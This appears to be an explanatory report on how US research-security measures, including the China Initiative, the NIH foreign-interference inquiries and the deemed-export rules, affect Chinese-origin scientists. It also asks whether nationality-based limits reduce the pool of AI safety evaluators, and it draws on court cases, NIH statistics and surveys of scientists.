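# Chilling effects on Chinese-origin scientists from US research-security policy and AI hiring limits

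## The rules, the people affected and the question at issue

Research security refers to the rules and checks the US government uses to try to stop foreign governments from improperly obtaining or influencing research. Since 2018 these efforts have focused mainly on China, and many Chinese-origin scientists (scientists born in China or of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship) have come to feel under suspicion. Similar rules now apply to AI companies and the government bodies that test AI models. AI safety evaluation is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The claim at issue is that nationality-based rules, which restrict people because of their citizenship or country of birth, deprive this field of skilled people without a matching gain in security. The claim could be wrong because the rules may drive away few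 people, or because the added security may be worth the loss.

Many people might be affected. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 policy article, cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a count in which 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. Both figures can include people who have since become US citizens, so neither shows how many people a nationality rule would stop. The figures also don't separate out the people who test models for safety.

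### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

Jeff Sessions, then Attorney General, launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 and put John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, in charge of it. The programme was meant to counter economic espionage and technology transfer linked to China, and most of it had little to do with universities. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals, several of which concern stolen trade secrets, foreign investment, telecommunications supply chains and unregistered foreign agents. One was to develop a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom, in the department's view, China was co-opting into transferring technology. None of the goals mentions ancestry or citizenship. Sessions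 told reporters at the launch that Chinese espionage now targeted research labs and universities as well as defence and intelligence agencies, the broadcaster VOA reported.

The Initiative ended on 23 February 2022 with a speech by Matthew Olsen, who had held Demers's old post since November. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said civil rights groups had told the department that the programme fed a narrative of bias against people of Chinese descent, and academics had told it that prosecutions over research grants created a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists. He did not concede that prosecutors had acted from bias, and said that genuine security concerns had driven them. But he said that by grouping cases under the name of one country, the department had helped create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or saw people with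 family or ethnic ties to China differently. He also argued on security grounds that distrust of the department alienates the communities the Chinese government targets.

He announced that the Initiative would be replaced by a strategy covering several hostile states, naming Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. He also promised that officials in Washington would supervise academic-integrity cases more closely. They would weigh the evidence of intent, how material the false statement was, and whether the case had any real connection to national or economic security. If a scientist had voluntarily corrected an earlier omission, that would count against prosecution.

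Whether the practice ended along with the name is in dispute. Immigration lawyers and activists said the Trump administration had stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists (Seth, 2026, *'China Initiative 2.0'*). One of the lawyers, former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher, told a panel in June 2026 that the country was clearly in a second China Initiative. He said that in most cases the investigations had not yet led to charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). The lawyers' and activists' impressions are hard to check because an investigation that never reaches a court leaves no public record.

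### Ancestry, birthplace, citizenship and ties

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish four facts about a person: ancestry, country of birth, citizenship, and current ties to institutions in China. For example, a machine-learning researcher who tests AI models for a company in San Francisco might have been born in Beijing and since become a US citizen.

The main nationality-based rule, the deemed-export rule, does not apply to her. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that foreigner's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls, explains in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. The State Department's separate rules on arms exports are stricter. According to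 *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its staff, they count every citizenship that a foreign person holds or has ever held, while the Commerce rules count only the most recent. But the State Department's rules also cover only foreign persons, so they no longer apply to her.

Rules about ties do apply to her, just as they would to a colleague born in Ohio. The National Science Foundation restricts awards to people in what the government calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes, and a separate law bars NASA from spending federal money on cooperation with China or Chinese companies. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, covers both. If her employer uses ties-based vetting, which checks a person's own contacts, finances, travel and conduct, she will go through that too.

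| Rule or practice | What it turns on | Does it reach her? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's deemed-export rule | Latest foreign citizenship or permanent residence | No |
| State Department's arms-export rules | Every foreign citizenship held, past or present | No, because she is a US citizen |
| Science-agency limits on talent programmes | Membership of a listed kind of programme | Only if she belongs to one |
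| NASA funding ban | Whether the project involves a Chinese partner | Only through such a project |
| Ties-based vetting by an employer | Contacts, finances, travel, conduct | Yes, if the post is sensitive |
| An employer's informal reluctance | Whatever the employer notices, including a name | Possibly, though no rule requires it |

If the woman in the example had instead become a Canadian citizen, a US employer would have to treat her as Canadian under the Commerce rules, and as both Canadian and Chinese under the State Department's. If she had kept her Chinese passport but obtained a green card, neither department would count her as a foreign person. Many Chinese nationals (citizens of the People's Republic) therefore fall outside what people loosely describe as rules against Chinese nationals.

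None of these rules refers to ancestry, but it still matters because colleagues, employers and investigators can see a person's name and face but not their citizenship. Researchers who study Chinese-origin scientists also often identify them by surname. This puts a naturalised citizen in the same group as a fourth-generation Californian and a doctoral student on a visa, although the law treats the student quite differently from the other two.

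### How the deemed-export rule works

BIS says in its FAQs that the rule exists because working side by side, in a laboratory or on a production floor, is the most effective way to pass on sensitive know-how. An employer has to answer five questions in order, most of them set out in *Part 734*, the section of BIS's export regulations that defines their scope.

1. Is the information controlled? The rule covers source code and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the government's control list. Compiled software is outside it, and so is anything already published.
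2. Will the employee receive it? A release can be as slight as a conversation, an email, or a look at equipment that reveals how it works.
3. Is the employee a foreign person? In the definition that BIS applies, this is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual, chiefly a refugee or someone granted asylum.
4. Which country counts? The law looks to the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence.
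5. Would sending the same technology to that country require a licence? If it would, and no exception applies, the employer must obtain one before the release.

The application is rather intrusive. Each one covers a single person, under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The employer sends copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing the job and the technology, a plan for keeping the technology from people without permission, and a résumé that must list military service and explain any gap in work or study. BIS also asks for place of birth, although it plays no part in deciding who needs a licence. Officials approve the application if they see no unacceptable risk that the technology will be diverted and if the employer accepts their conditions, which include a yearly report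 on the person's immigration and job status. The licence requirement ends if the person gets a green card.

BIS states explicitly that the regulations do not govern employment, so they do not forbid hiring a Chinese national. Existing exceptions let employers release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, as the Just Security article points out. After hiring a Chinese national, the employer must therefore keep the new employee away from the controlled work while the licence application is pending. The State Department's arms rules are stricter, with a standing policy of denying applications for Chinese nationals.

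The same regulations contain a less strict rule that applies only to companies abroad. A foreign firm that already has permission to hold US technology may in some circumstances share it with an employee from a third country after screening that employee for "substantive contacts" with listed countries. Under this rule, nationality alone does not prohibit access. Inside the United States, a person's citizenship or residence status determines whether the employer needs a licence, and officials consider contacts and conduct only when they review the application.

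### The exemption for fundamental research

Those five questions do not arise for most university science. In 1985 the Reagan administration set a policy that the results of basic and applied research which scientists ordinarily publish and share should stay as free of restriction as possible. The export rules follow that policy by excluding technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication. A doctoral student from Shanghai can therefore join a machine-learning group that publishes all its work without anyone needing a licence for what she learns from its results.

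However, the exemption covers only what comes out of the research, not controlled technology that someone brings in to carry it out, according to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It also lapses once a researcher or company decides to keep results proprietary. LBNL, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, warns its staff that a project loses the exemption if it accepts limits on publication or citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. A university group that turned away Chinese nationals out of caution could therefore become subject to the rules it was trying to avoid. The regulation is somewhat more lenient than that warning when the government imposes the limits on research it funds, because the results can still qualify once the team has satisfied the controls and is free to publish.

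Lawyers at Mayer Brown think the exemption is under pressure. They cite a 2021 presidential memorandum on research security, newer conditions on grants, and a bill that would cut off federal money for fundamental research done with many Chinese universities. The exemption was never much use to companies that keep their best models and methods secret.

### Why safety evaluators meet these rules

AI safety evaluators try to find out what harm a model could do. They write tasks, such as planning a break-in to a test network or solving a step in making a pathogen, run the model on them many times, and judge how much real help it gave. The results are most useful before release, while the company can still add safeguards or hold the model back, so evaluators often work with models the public has never seen. These internal versions are typically more capable and less restrained than the public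 ones.

The Just Security article argues that testing a model's chemical, biological or cyber abilities could release information controlled under export law to whoever runs the test, even if the model is not a controlled item, because the output may be the kind of know-how the rules cover. On that reading, the evaluator is more exposed to export law than most of the engineers who built the model.

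The law's reach beyond particular outputs is unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it has since chosen not to enforce it. Even that control exempted regular employees of companies headquartered in the most trusted group of countries, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Between 2009 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised three times that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) contrasts that advice with the department's short-lived June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, which treated access as an export.

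### Three ways of losing people, and how to see them

Skilled people can be lost through formal exclusion, employers' caution, or their own withdrawal. In formal exclusion, a rule or a refused licence keeps someone from the work. Employers may also be more cautious than the law requires. A company may lawfully hire a Chinese national to test its models, but if it has to apply for a licence and can't be sure of getting one, it may choose another candidate because that is simpler. It may be just as cautious about hiring a US citizen with a Chinese name.

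Withdrawal is a person's own decision to leave, stay away, or avoid certain work. One cause is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear suspicion or punishment. Kai Li, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Physics World that colleagues were not applying for federal grants because they feared reprisals (*Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*). The deemed-export rule cannot exclude the researcher born in Beijing, but an employer can still pass her over, and she can decide that the work is not worth the risk.

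Each kind of loss shows up in different evidence. Regulations, licence decisions and court files document whom the government restricted or charged, on what grounds, and with what result. They don't show how many other people changed their plans after reading the news. Surveys measure fear and intention, but worried people may be more likely to respond, and many who say they are thinking of leaving will stay. Counts of departures omit students who never applied. They also don't record why people left, and China's heavy recruiting over the same years could explain some of the moves.

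Difference-in-differences studies come closest to showing cause. They compare the change over time in an affected group, such as scientists with collaborators in China, with the change in a similar group that the policy did not affect. The results depend on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the policy, and they cover only what databases record, such as papers, grants and changes of employer. Employers' caution is the hardest to document because companies seldom publish their reasons for not hiring someone. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases and from what staff tell reporters.

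Nearly all the systematic evidence concerns universities, and direct data on AI safety evaluators are scarce or missing. Academics depend on federal grants, and prosecutors built many of their cases on the disclosure forms for those grants. An evaluator at a private company may never fill in such a form, so the fear that spread through universities could be weaker in companies. But formal exclusion is likely to be stronger there, because evaluators work on secret models without the exemption that covers most academic research.

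## What the investigations and prosecutions found

Scientists who stopped applying for grants, or began to think of leaving, were reacting to what they had seen happen to colleagues. The criminal cases are documented in public court files, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, conducted its own inquiries privately. Those inquiries ended far more careers than the prosecutions did.

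### What the China Initiative charged

The Justice Department never published a full list of its China Initiative cases, so the most complete figures come from journalists. Reporters at MIT Technology Review found the court documents behind each of the department's press releases. The two did not always match, one reporter said in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). The reporters also included cases that officials had acknowledged but left off the department's website.

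Their database, published in December 2021, held 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, including US citizens as well as Chinese nationals, according to The China Project's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative* (2022). Nineteen cases, about a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets for a company or a foreign government. Twenty-three cases, or 30 percent, concerned what the reporters called research integrity, which usually meant that a scientist had not disclosed ties to China. The rest included hacking and export violations.

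By then about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Many of the other cases were still open, and some defendants were hackers in China who were never likely to appear in a US court. Critics often overlook this and cite the figure as if prosecutors had lost the other three quarters.

Later summaries disagree, and some are wrong. The law firm Nixon Peabody, which defends academics, wrote in *US scientists and executives under renewed scrutiny over China ties* (2025) that most Initiative cases were fraud charges against academic scientists. By the database's count, fewer than a third of the cases concerned research integrity. China Focus' *Fears of a China Initiative Revival Stir Anxiety Among Chinese American Academics* reported that Jeremy Wu, co-founder of the advocacy group APA Justice, said the programme prosecuted more than two dozen scientists, none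 of them for espionage or trade-secret theft. That is true only if "scientists" means academics, because the department also prosecuted several researchers in industry for stealing trade secrets, as Mitch Ambrose noted for the American Physical Society while the programme was still running.

Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen indicted academics, the overwhelming majority of them charged over errors in government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators. More of those cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction.

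### Cases against professors

In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to The Wire China, Chen was born in China, had become a US citizen and had taught at MIT since 2001. Because he was a citizen, export law treated him as an American. Prosecutors alleged that he had hidden several Chinese roles from MIT and the Department of Energy. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) lists them: "overseas expert" for the Chinese government at the request of its New York consulate, adviser to a university in southern China and to the China Scholarship Council, grant reviewer for China's national science foundation, and "strategic scientist" for a Chinese-owned enterprise. Over the same period he had accepted $19 million from the Energy Department and other US agencies. The charges also covered a bank account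 in China, but they did not include passing secrets to anyone.

Chen's arrest caused an outcry among his colleagues at MIT. A judge dismissed all the charges a year later, on 20 January 2022, after prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain them, as Thomas (2022) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Prosecutors acknowledged that Chen had not been obliged to disclose those affiliations, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. This was a more basic problem than the lack of evidence that some accounts cite. Many academics had similar Chinese affiliations, which may be why his case frightened so many of them. Chen described a heavy emotional toll on his wife and children in an interview quoted in AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*.

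The case against Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee also ended without a conviction. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at a Beijing university while he worked on NASA grants, which are subject to the ban on NASA cooperation with China. The Intercept (2021) reported that the case went to trial and the jury could not agree. One juror told its reporters that "it was the most ridiculous case." A federal judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. The China Project wrote incorrectly that the Justice Department had dropped the case.

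Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was among the first US researchers arrested under the China Initiative. A jury convicted him on four counts. A judge threw out three of them in September 2022, according to Robitzski's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*, and an appeals court reversed the fourth in 2024. By then the university had fired him. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil-liberties lawyers, argued while Tao was awaiting trial that his prosecution and Hu's turned employment and administrative matters into crimes.

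Prosecutors won some cases, the best known against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese origin. Investigators asked him directly whether he had taken part in a Chinese talent programme, and he denied it. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offences. He was sentenced to six months of house arrest and no further time in prison. The China Project quoted Peter Zeidenberg, a lawyer who represented around a dozen researchers under investigation, as saying that people like Lieber lie "because they are afraid".

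Song-Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying on grant applications to hide his work for China, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. His case shows that non-disclosure could be serious, provable fraud. Prosecutors could show that Zheng and Lieber had deliberately lied to the government, whereas Chen had only omitted information that the forms had not required.

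### The NIH inquiries

In late 2018, NIH began sending emails to about 100 institutions, asking them to investigate faculty members. Most often it suspected that a researcher was using part of a grant for work in China through an undeclared affiliation. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023), published in the journal *Science*, found that four years later, 103 of the 246 scientists named in those letters (42 percent) had lost their jobs. Most of them had been tenured.

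NIH has since published its own figures through March 2025. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency received allegations about 667 scientists and contacted the institutions of 263. Of those 263, 116 (44 percent) resigned or were dismissed. Institutions barred another 57 from NIH grants, and 210 stopped serving on NIH's peer-review panels. NIH lists only three criminal convictions (Lieber, Zheng, and Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University) and three civil settlements, all with research institutions. Fifty cases led to repayments totaling $36.9 million, and in most of those cases NIH recovered the money without the Justice Department.

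NIH staff found at least one serious violation in 228 of the 263 cases, or 87 percent, and no violation in only seven. A "serious violation" here means failing to disclose a foreign grant, a talent award, a patent, a stake in a company or another financial conflict of interest, so a scientist could commit one without passing on anything secret. NIH found undisclosed grant support in 190 cases and membership of a talent programme in 139. These breaches matter because an agency that does not know about a second grant may be paying for the same work twice. Outsiders have almost no way to judge whether the breaches justified ending a career.

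Michael Lauer, who ran the effort at NIH, said secrecy was needed to protect the scientists' privacy. Universities treated the cases as personnel matters and would not discuss them. Of the five scientists Mervis described, only one had gone public before, and only one had fought back successfully, winning a large settlement from the university that dismissed her. No judge or jury tested the evidence against most of the others. A professor who resigned after an NIH letter never reached the stage at which the case against Chen failed, when prosecutors had to show that he had a duty to disclose.

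By June 2020, the FBI had played some part in close to a third of these inquiries, Lauer said in a presentation quoted by The Intercept. Its involvement blurred the line between a grant audit and a criminal investigation. New cases peaked in 2019 and have declined since.

### The Justice Department's defence and its review

The department has argued that it acted on a real threat, not on anyone's ancestry. In the speech that ended the Initiative, Olsen said prosecutors had brought four espionage cases involving China in recent years, and that Chinese agents had stolen things ranging from advanced semiconductor technology to seeds that had taken years to develop. He said the department was concerned with the Chinese government, the Communist Party and their agents, "not the Chinese people or those of Chinese descent".

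Olsen also said he had found no racial bias in the department's work, according to Ambrose. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Call out Chinese Spying for the Threat it Is*, treats the review as having cleared the prosecutors, and objects that the department closed a useful programme over appearances. Olsen's own description of the review does not fully support that reading. He began it after taking office in November 2021 and announced the result in February 2022. He called its purpose forward-looking, and said the key question was whether the Initiative still suited the department's strategic needs. In his speech, he gave no statistics on charging decisions and did not mention comparing Chinese-origin suspects with others. Such a review could easily miss any bias that existed. It is also not an admission of bias, since Olsen conceded only a harmful perception of it.

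According to the Cipher Brief article, the department cited a low conviction rate as a reason for closing the programme, but the text of the speech does not mention conviction rates.

Olsen said prosecutors would now consider civil or administrative remedies instead of criminal charges, and that the funding agencies had primary responsibility for research integrity. Many scientists welcomed this at the time, and it was good news for anyone facing prison, but the NIH figures suggest that administrative remedies can also seriously damage a career.

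### Was it profiling?

The fact that nearly 90 percent of defendants were of Chinese heritage does not show that investigators picked people by ancestry. The Initiative looked for offences linked to China, and the people in US laboratories who hold posts, grants and collaborations in China are mostly of Chinese origin. An even-handed programme with the same target would also have charged many of them.

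A proper test would compare researchers who had all left a paid foreign post off a grant form and see whom the investigators pursued. It would include researchers of Chinese and other origins, with posts in China and in other countries such as Germany. Nobody has the data, because researchers who left out a German post and never attracted attention do not appear in any file.

Only indirect tests remain, and one is to compare how cases end. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against Chinese-origin defendants, more of those cases should fail. The legal scholar Andrew Kim examined cases under the Act from 1996 to 2020 in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), a study for the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, that is now in the House record. He found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly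 less likely to be convicted, MIT Technology Review reported. Just under half of all the defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China, a much lower share than officials had cited when they argued for the Initiative.

This is probably the best statistical evidence of bias in the case record, but it has limits. Studies of this kind usually infer ancestry from defendants' names, which groups US citizens with Chinese nationals. Some defendants leave for China before trial, which lowers the conviction rate however strong the evidence was, unless a study excludes them. Most importantly, prosecutors did not use the Economic Espionage Act against Chen, Hu or Tao, so a pattern in trade-secret cases, many of them against company employees, is only suggestive about professors.

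Trends over time are even less informative. An earlier article in the Cardozo Law Review, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, found that people with Chinese names made up 17 percent of defendants under the Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent after that. The rise came well before the China Initiative. It could mean that prosecutors had become more suspicious of Chinese-origin employees, that China was stealing more, or both. The share also depends heavily on which cases are counted. In the Cato Institute's much broader list of people identified as spies between 1990 and 2019, which includes many who broke arms-export laws, 12.4 percent were born in China.

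NIH groups its cases by who first raised the concern, which allows another rough check. The table gives each figure as a share of the cases from that source.

| Who raised the concern | Cases | Link to China | Asian scientists | White scientists | Serious violation found | Resigned or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 130 | 90% | 78% | 18% | 83% | 35% |
| Self-disclosure | 81 | 84% | 65% | 30% | 86% | 56% |
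| FBI | 52 | 100% | 81% | 6% | 96% | 50% |

The FBI's 52 referrals all concerned China and included only three white scientists. The white share was much larger among self-disclosed cases, which the government did not choose. That difference looks like selection, although NIH cautions that nearly a quarter of the self-disclosed cases came from one institution, the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, and the FBI was looking only for links to China. However, if the bureau had referred people on little more than a Chinese name, many referrals would probably have turned up no serious violation, but NIH found one in 50 of the 52. Violation rates by race would be more telling, but NIH doesn't publish them.

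Errors in individual cases may also point to bias. In 2015, three years before the Initiative, prosecutors accused the physicist Xiaoxing Xi of sharing the design of a sensitive device called a pocket heater with colleagues in China. Gorski and Toomey write that the government had its facts entirely wrong. Investigators might have checked less carefully because Xi's background made them suspicious, but if they didn't understand the physics, they could have made the same mistake about anyone.

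The record is consistent with bias but does not prove it. Investigators chose to look for ties to China, and that was enough to put Chinese-origin scientists under far more scrutiny than their colleagues, even if every official was fair. A scientist deciding whether to apply for a grant faces the same risk whether or not officials are biased.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Claims of a "China Initiative 2.0" rest heavily on accounts from defence lawyers. In March 2025 the law firm Nixon Peabody wrote that the number of professors and universities contacting it about approaches from law enforcement was "startling". In June 2026 Seth reported that Robert Fisher, a partner at the firm, spoke of a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations and said many of his clients had had their homes searched or had been stopped at the border. Because both accounts come from the same firm, they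 are not independent confirmation. Lawyers who specialise in such cases will hear from worried scientists first and have a commercial interest in the subject, although Fisher was describing his own caseload.

Many of the public charges involve the University of Michigan. In June 2025 news broke that prosecutors had accused two Chinese researchers of smuggling a fungus, a case Gioia (2025) followed for a student paper in *What Ever Happened to the Michigan Fungus Smugglers?*. One of them, Yunqing Jian, pleaded guilty that November, and the government deported her. More cases over biological samples followed. Jerome Gorgon, the US Attorney in Detroit, called them part of "a long and alarming pattern of criminal activities" by Chinese nationals at the university, in a statement quoted by The Blaze in *Chinese researcher dies at scandal-ridden University of Michigan*. According to Terrill (2026),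 in *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*, investigators in May 2026 accused Chuan Wang of claiming modest jobs on his visa applications when he was publicly known in China for his work on military drones. If true, this is closer to a real security concern than anything in the Chen case.

The Michigan cases differ from most of the academic prosecutions of 2018 to 2022. The Initiative's best-known defendants were established professors, several of them US citizens, and the evidence was in their grant paperwork. The Michigan cases involve visiting or junior researchers who are Chinese nationals, and they concern biological samples and visa forms. These researchers can lose the right to stay in the country without being convicted, so counts of court outcomes will show less of what happens to them than they did for professors.

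### The death of Danhao Wang

The event that has most alarmed Chinese researchers in this period is the suicide of Danhao Wang, a 31-year-old semiconductor scientist at Michigan who had not been charged and had no connection to the drone case. He died on the university's campus in March 2026, a day after federal officers questioned him. For months the government would not confirm the questioning, and in April Fox News' *China cries foul after college researcher’s fatal fall* still described it as a claim by Chinese officials.

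The campus police report, which two Detroit newspapers obtained in September, settled that point. World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide of University of Michigan* (2026) describes it in detail. The site is openly partisan and blames Wang's death on a political campaign against Chinese researchers, but it takes the sequence of events largely from the report. On the morning of 18 March, two Homeland Security officers came to Wang's home. One offered to reschedule because of the cold, but Wang wanted to talk, and they spoke for about half an hour in a coffee shop. The next morning he spent two and a half hours with John Minock, a defence lawyer who had represented Chinese researchers in the smuggling cases. Minock later said that Wang had been "extraordinarily anxious" and that he had tried to reassure him. That night Wang told a friend that his lawyer thought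 the matter was not serious, and he died soon afterwards.

The police report does not give the officers' names or what they asked. In its early coverage, CBS News' *Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead* noted that officials had not said whether the interview was part of an investigation. The accounts of Wang's last minutes also conflict. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (环球时报, 2026) points out the discrepancy in *新进展！中国学者在美国坠楼疑云，一重要涉案方身份曝光*, its summary of the Detroit coverage. According to an earlier autopsy report, a colleague saw Wang arguing with someone on the phone, while according to the police report, he was talking to a friend in a corridor.

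China's foreign ministry said that US questioning of its students and scholars without cause had produced a serious chilling effect, and it demanded a full investigation. An organiser from the activist group CODEPINK told CBS that Wang Danhao's death was part of a pattern of repeated targeting. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the officers threatened him or asked routine questions, so the timing suggests but does not establish that the questioning contributed to his death. According to *What happened before Chinese scientist Wang Danhao took his life* (Xin, 2026), he had already secured a faculty post at the University of Science and Technology of China and planned to return in May, so he is not an example of a scientist whom the questioning drove back to China.

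The effect on his colleagues is a little easier to document. About 60 percent of the university's postdoctoral researchers are international workers, and their union advised its members not to speak to law enforcement without a lawyer present. One of the union's organisers described a climate of fear among immigrant workers from all countries, not only China.

### Attempts to revive the programme

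In July 2025 lawmakers called for the China Initiative to return, KEYT reported. House Republicans took a different approach in May 2026. AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026) describes a bill to further restrict US-funded scientists' work with Chinese entities, a committee report on hundreds of cases in which NASA had "potentially" broken its own ban, and a letter asking nine universities about attempts by China and other adversaries to influence them. The bill would restrict collaborations regardless of where a researcher was born, but it would affect Chinese-origin scientists more because they are more likely to have former classmates and supervisors working in China.

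## What Chinese-origin scientists say in surveys

The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries reached a few hundred scientists directly. Researchers used surveys to learn whether the investigations also frightened people who never heard from an investigator. The two most relevant surveys date from 2021 and early 2022.

### What professors said in 2021 and 2022

For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group for Asian American academics, administered the survey online from December 2021 to March 2022. The paper is also the source of widely quoted figures on how many scientists of Chinese descent left the US.

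In *Reverse Brain Drain?*, Stanford's research centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI) summarises the study. Seventy-two percent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 42 percent were afraid of conducting research. Sixty-one percent had considered leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those with federal grants wished to avoid applying again. Yet 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology, and only 35 percent felt unwelcome, about half the share who felt unsafe.

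Two of these figures are often quoted imprecisely. In the preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), the 72 percent combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure. The 45 percent refers only to current and past federal grant holders. They numbered 445, or 34 percent of the whole sample.

The questionnaire offered five reasons for feeling unsafe, and respondents could choose more than one. Sixty-seven percent chose US government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, 65 percent chose anti-Asian hate and violence, and 38 percent chose US officials' attacks on the Chinese government. Thirty-seven percent worried that the US or Chinese government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators for something they said or did, and 31 percent worried that someone might report them to one of the two governments.

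Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid applying for grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 65 percent thought their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. The fear of liability was reasonable at the time, because Gang Chen was still facing charges when the survey opened.

During the four months of the survey, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a judge dismissed the case against Chen, and the Justice Department closed the China Initiative. The answers therefore reflect opinion near the height of the alarm, and can't show whether closing the programme eased scientists' fears.

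### Differences by field and rank

Professors in engineering and computer science, the surveyed fields closest to AI, were more likely than others to fear conducting research, according to Stanford SCCEI. So were life scientists, senior professors, men and holders of federal grants. Engineers and computer scientists were also more likely to avoid federal grants, as were senior professors and staff at public universities.

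Junior professors and grant holders, however, were more likely to consider moving abroad, and the Stanford summary does not list computer scientists as another such group. Senior professors may have more to fear because they have had longer to build the Chinese appointments and collaborations that investigators look for, while younger ones may find it easier to move. The survey did not test either explanation. If both are right, a university could lose young staff while its senior staff stay and stop applying for money.

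### The survey that also asked other scientists

Xie and colleagues surveyed only scientists of Chinese descent, so their survey doesn't show how a typical American professor would have answered. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Lee and Li, 2021) included a comparison group. Lee and Li, who both worked at the University of Arizona, partnered with the Committee of 100, which also sponsored the study of Economic Espionage Act cases.

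Researchers collected the names of 75,762 graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors in science and engineering from the websites of 83 leading research universities. Between May and July 2021, they invited all 14,247 people with Chinese surnames, and an equal number chosen at random from the rest, to take the survey. They received 1,949 usable replies, a response rate of 6.8 percent. They grouped respondents by self-described ethnicity rather than surname. Of the respondents, 658 were of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship, and 782 were not. The comparisons exclude the other 509, who did not state their ethnicity.

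In Lee and Li's survey, 50.7 percent of the Chinese scientists said they felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with 11.7 percent of the non-Chinese scientists. The non-Chinese group included 136 scientists from other Asian backgrounds, whose answers Lee and Li reported separately.

| Answer | Chinese | Other Asian | Non-Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared government surveillance | 50.7% | 25.6% | 8.8% |
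| Felt racially profiled by the government | 42.2% | 27.1% | 4.7% |
| Had difficulty getting US research funding because of race, nationality or origin | 38.4% | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Met professional obstacles, such as in promotion, for the same reason | 37.5% | 37.1% | 10.9% |
| Limited contact with collaborators in China (only those who had worked with China) | 40.6% | 13.9% | 12.6% |

The middle column helps separate suspicion of China from a broader disadvantage that Asian scientists share. Chinese and other Asian scientists reported professional obstacles at almost the same rate, so the China Initiative probably explains little of that problem. But Chinese scientists were twice as likely as other Asian scientists to fear surveillance. The last row is the most informative because it measures behavior. Among scientists who had worked with China, Chinese scientists were about three times as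 likely as non-Asian scientists to have cut back contact, while other Asian scientists were no more likely to have done so. However, only 36 people from other Asian backgrounds answered that question, and five of them had cut back, so a few different answers would change the figure considerably.

Citizenship accounts for part of the gap. Based on the counts in the report, about two-thirds of the Chinese respondents were foreign citizens, versus about a fifth of the comparison group, and anyone whose right to stay depends on a visa has more reason to fear the government. But 40 percent of the Chinese scientists who were US citizens feared surveillance, compared with 55.9 percent of those who were not. US citizens are not subject to deemed-export rules and do not need visas, so their answers are strong evidence that the fear extends well beyond the people nationality-based rules cover.

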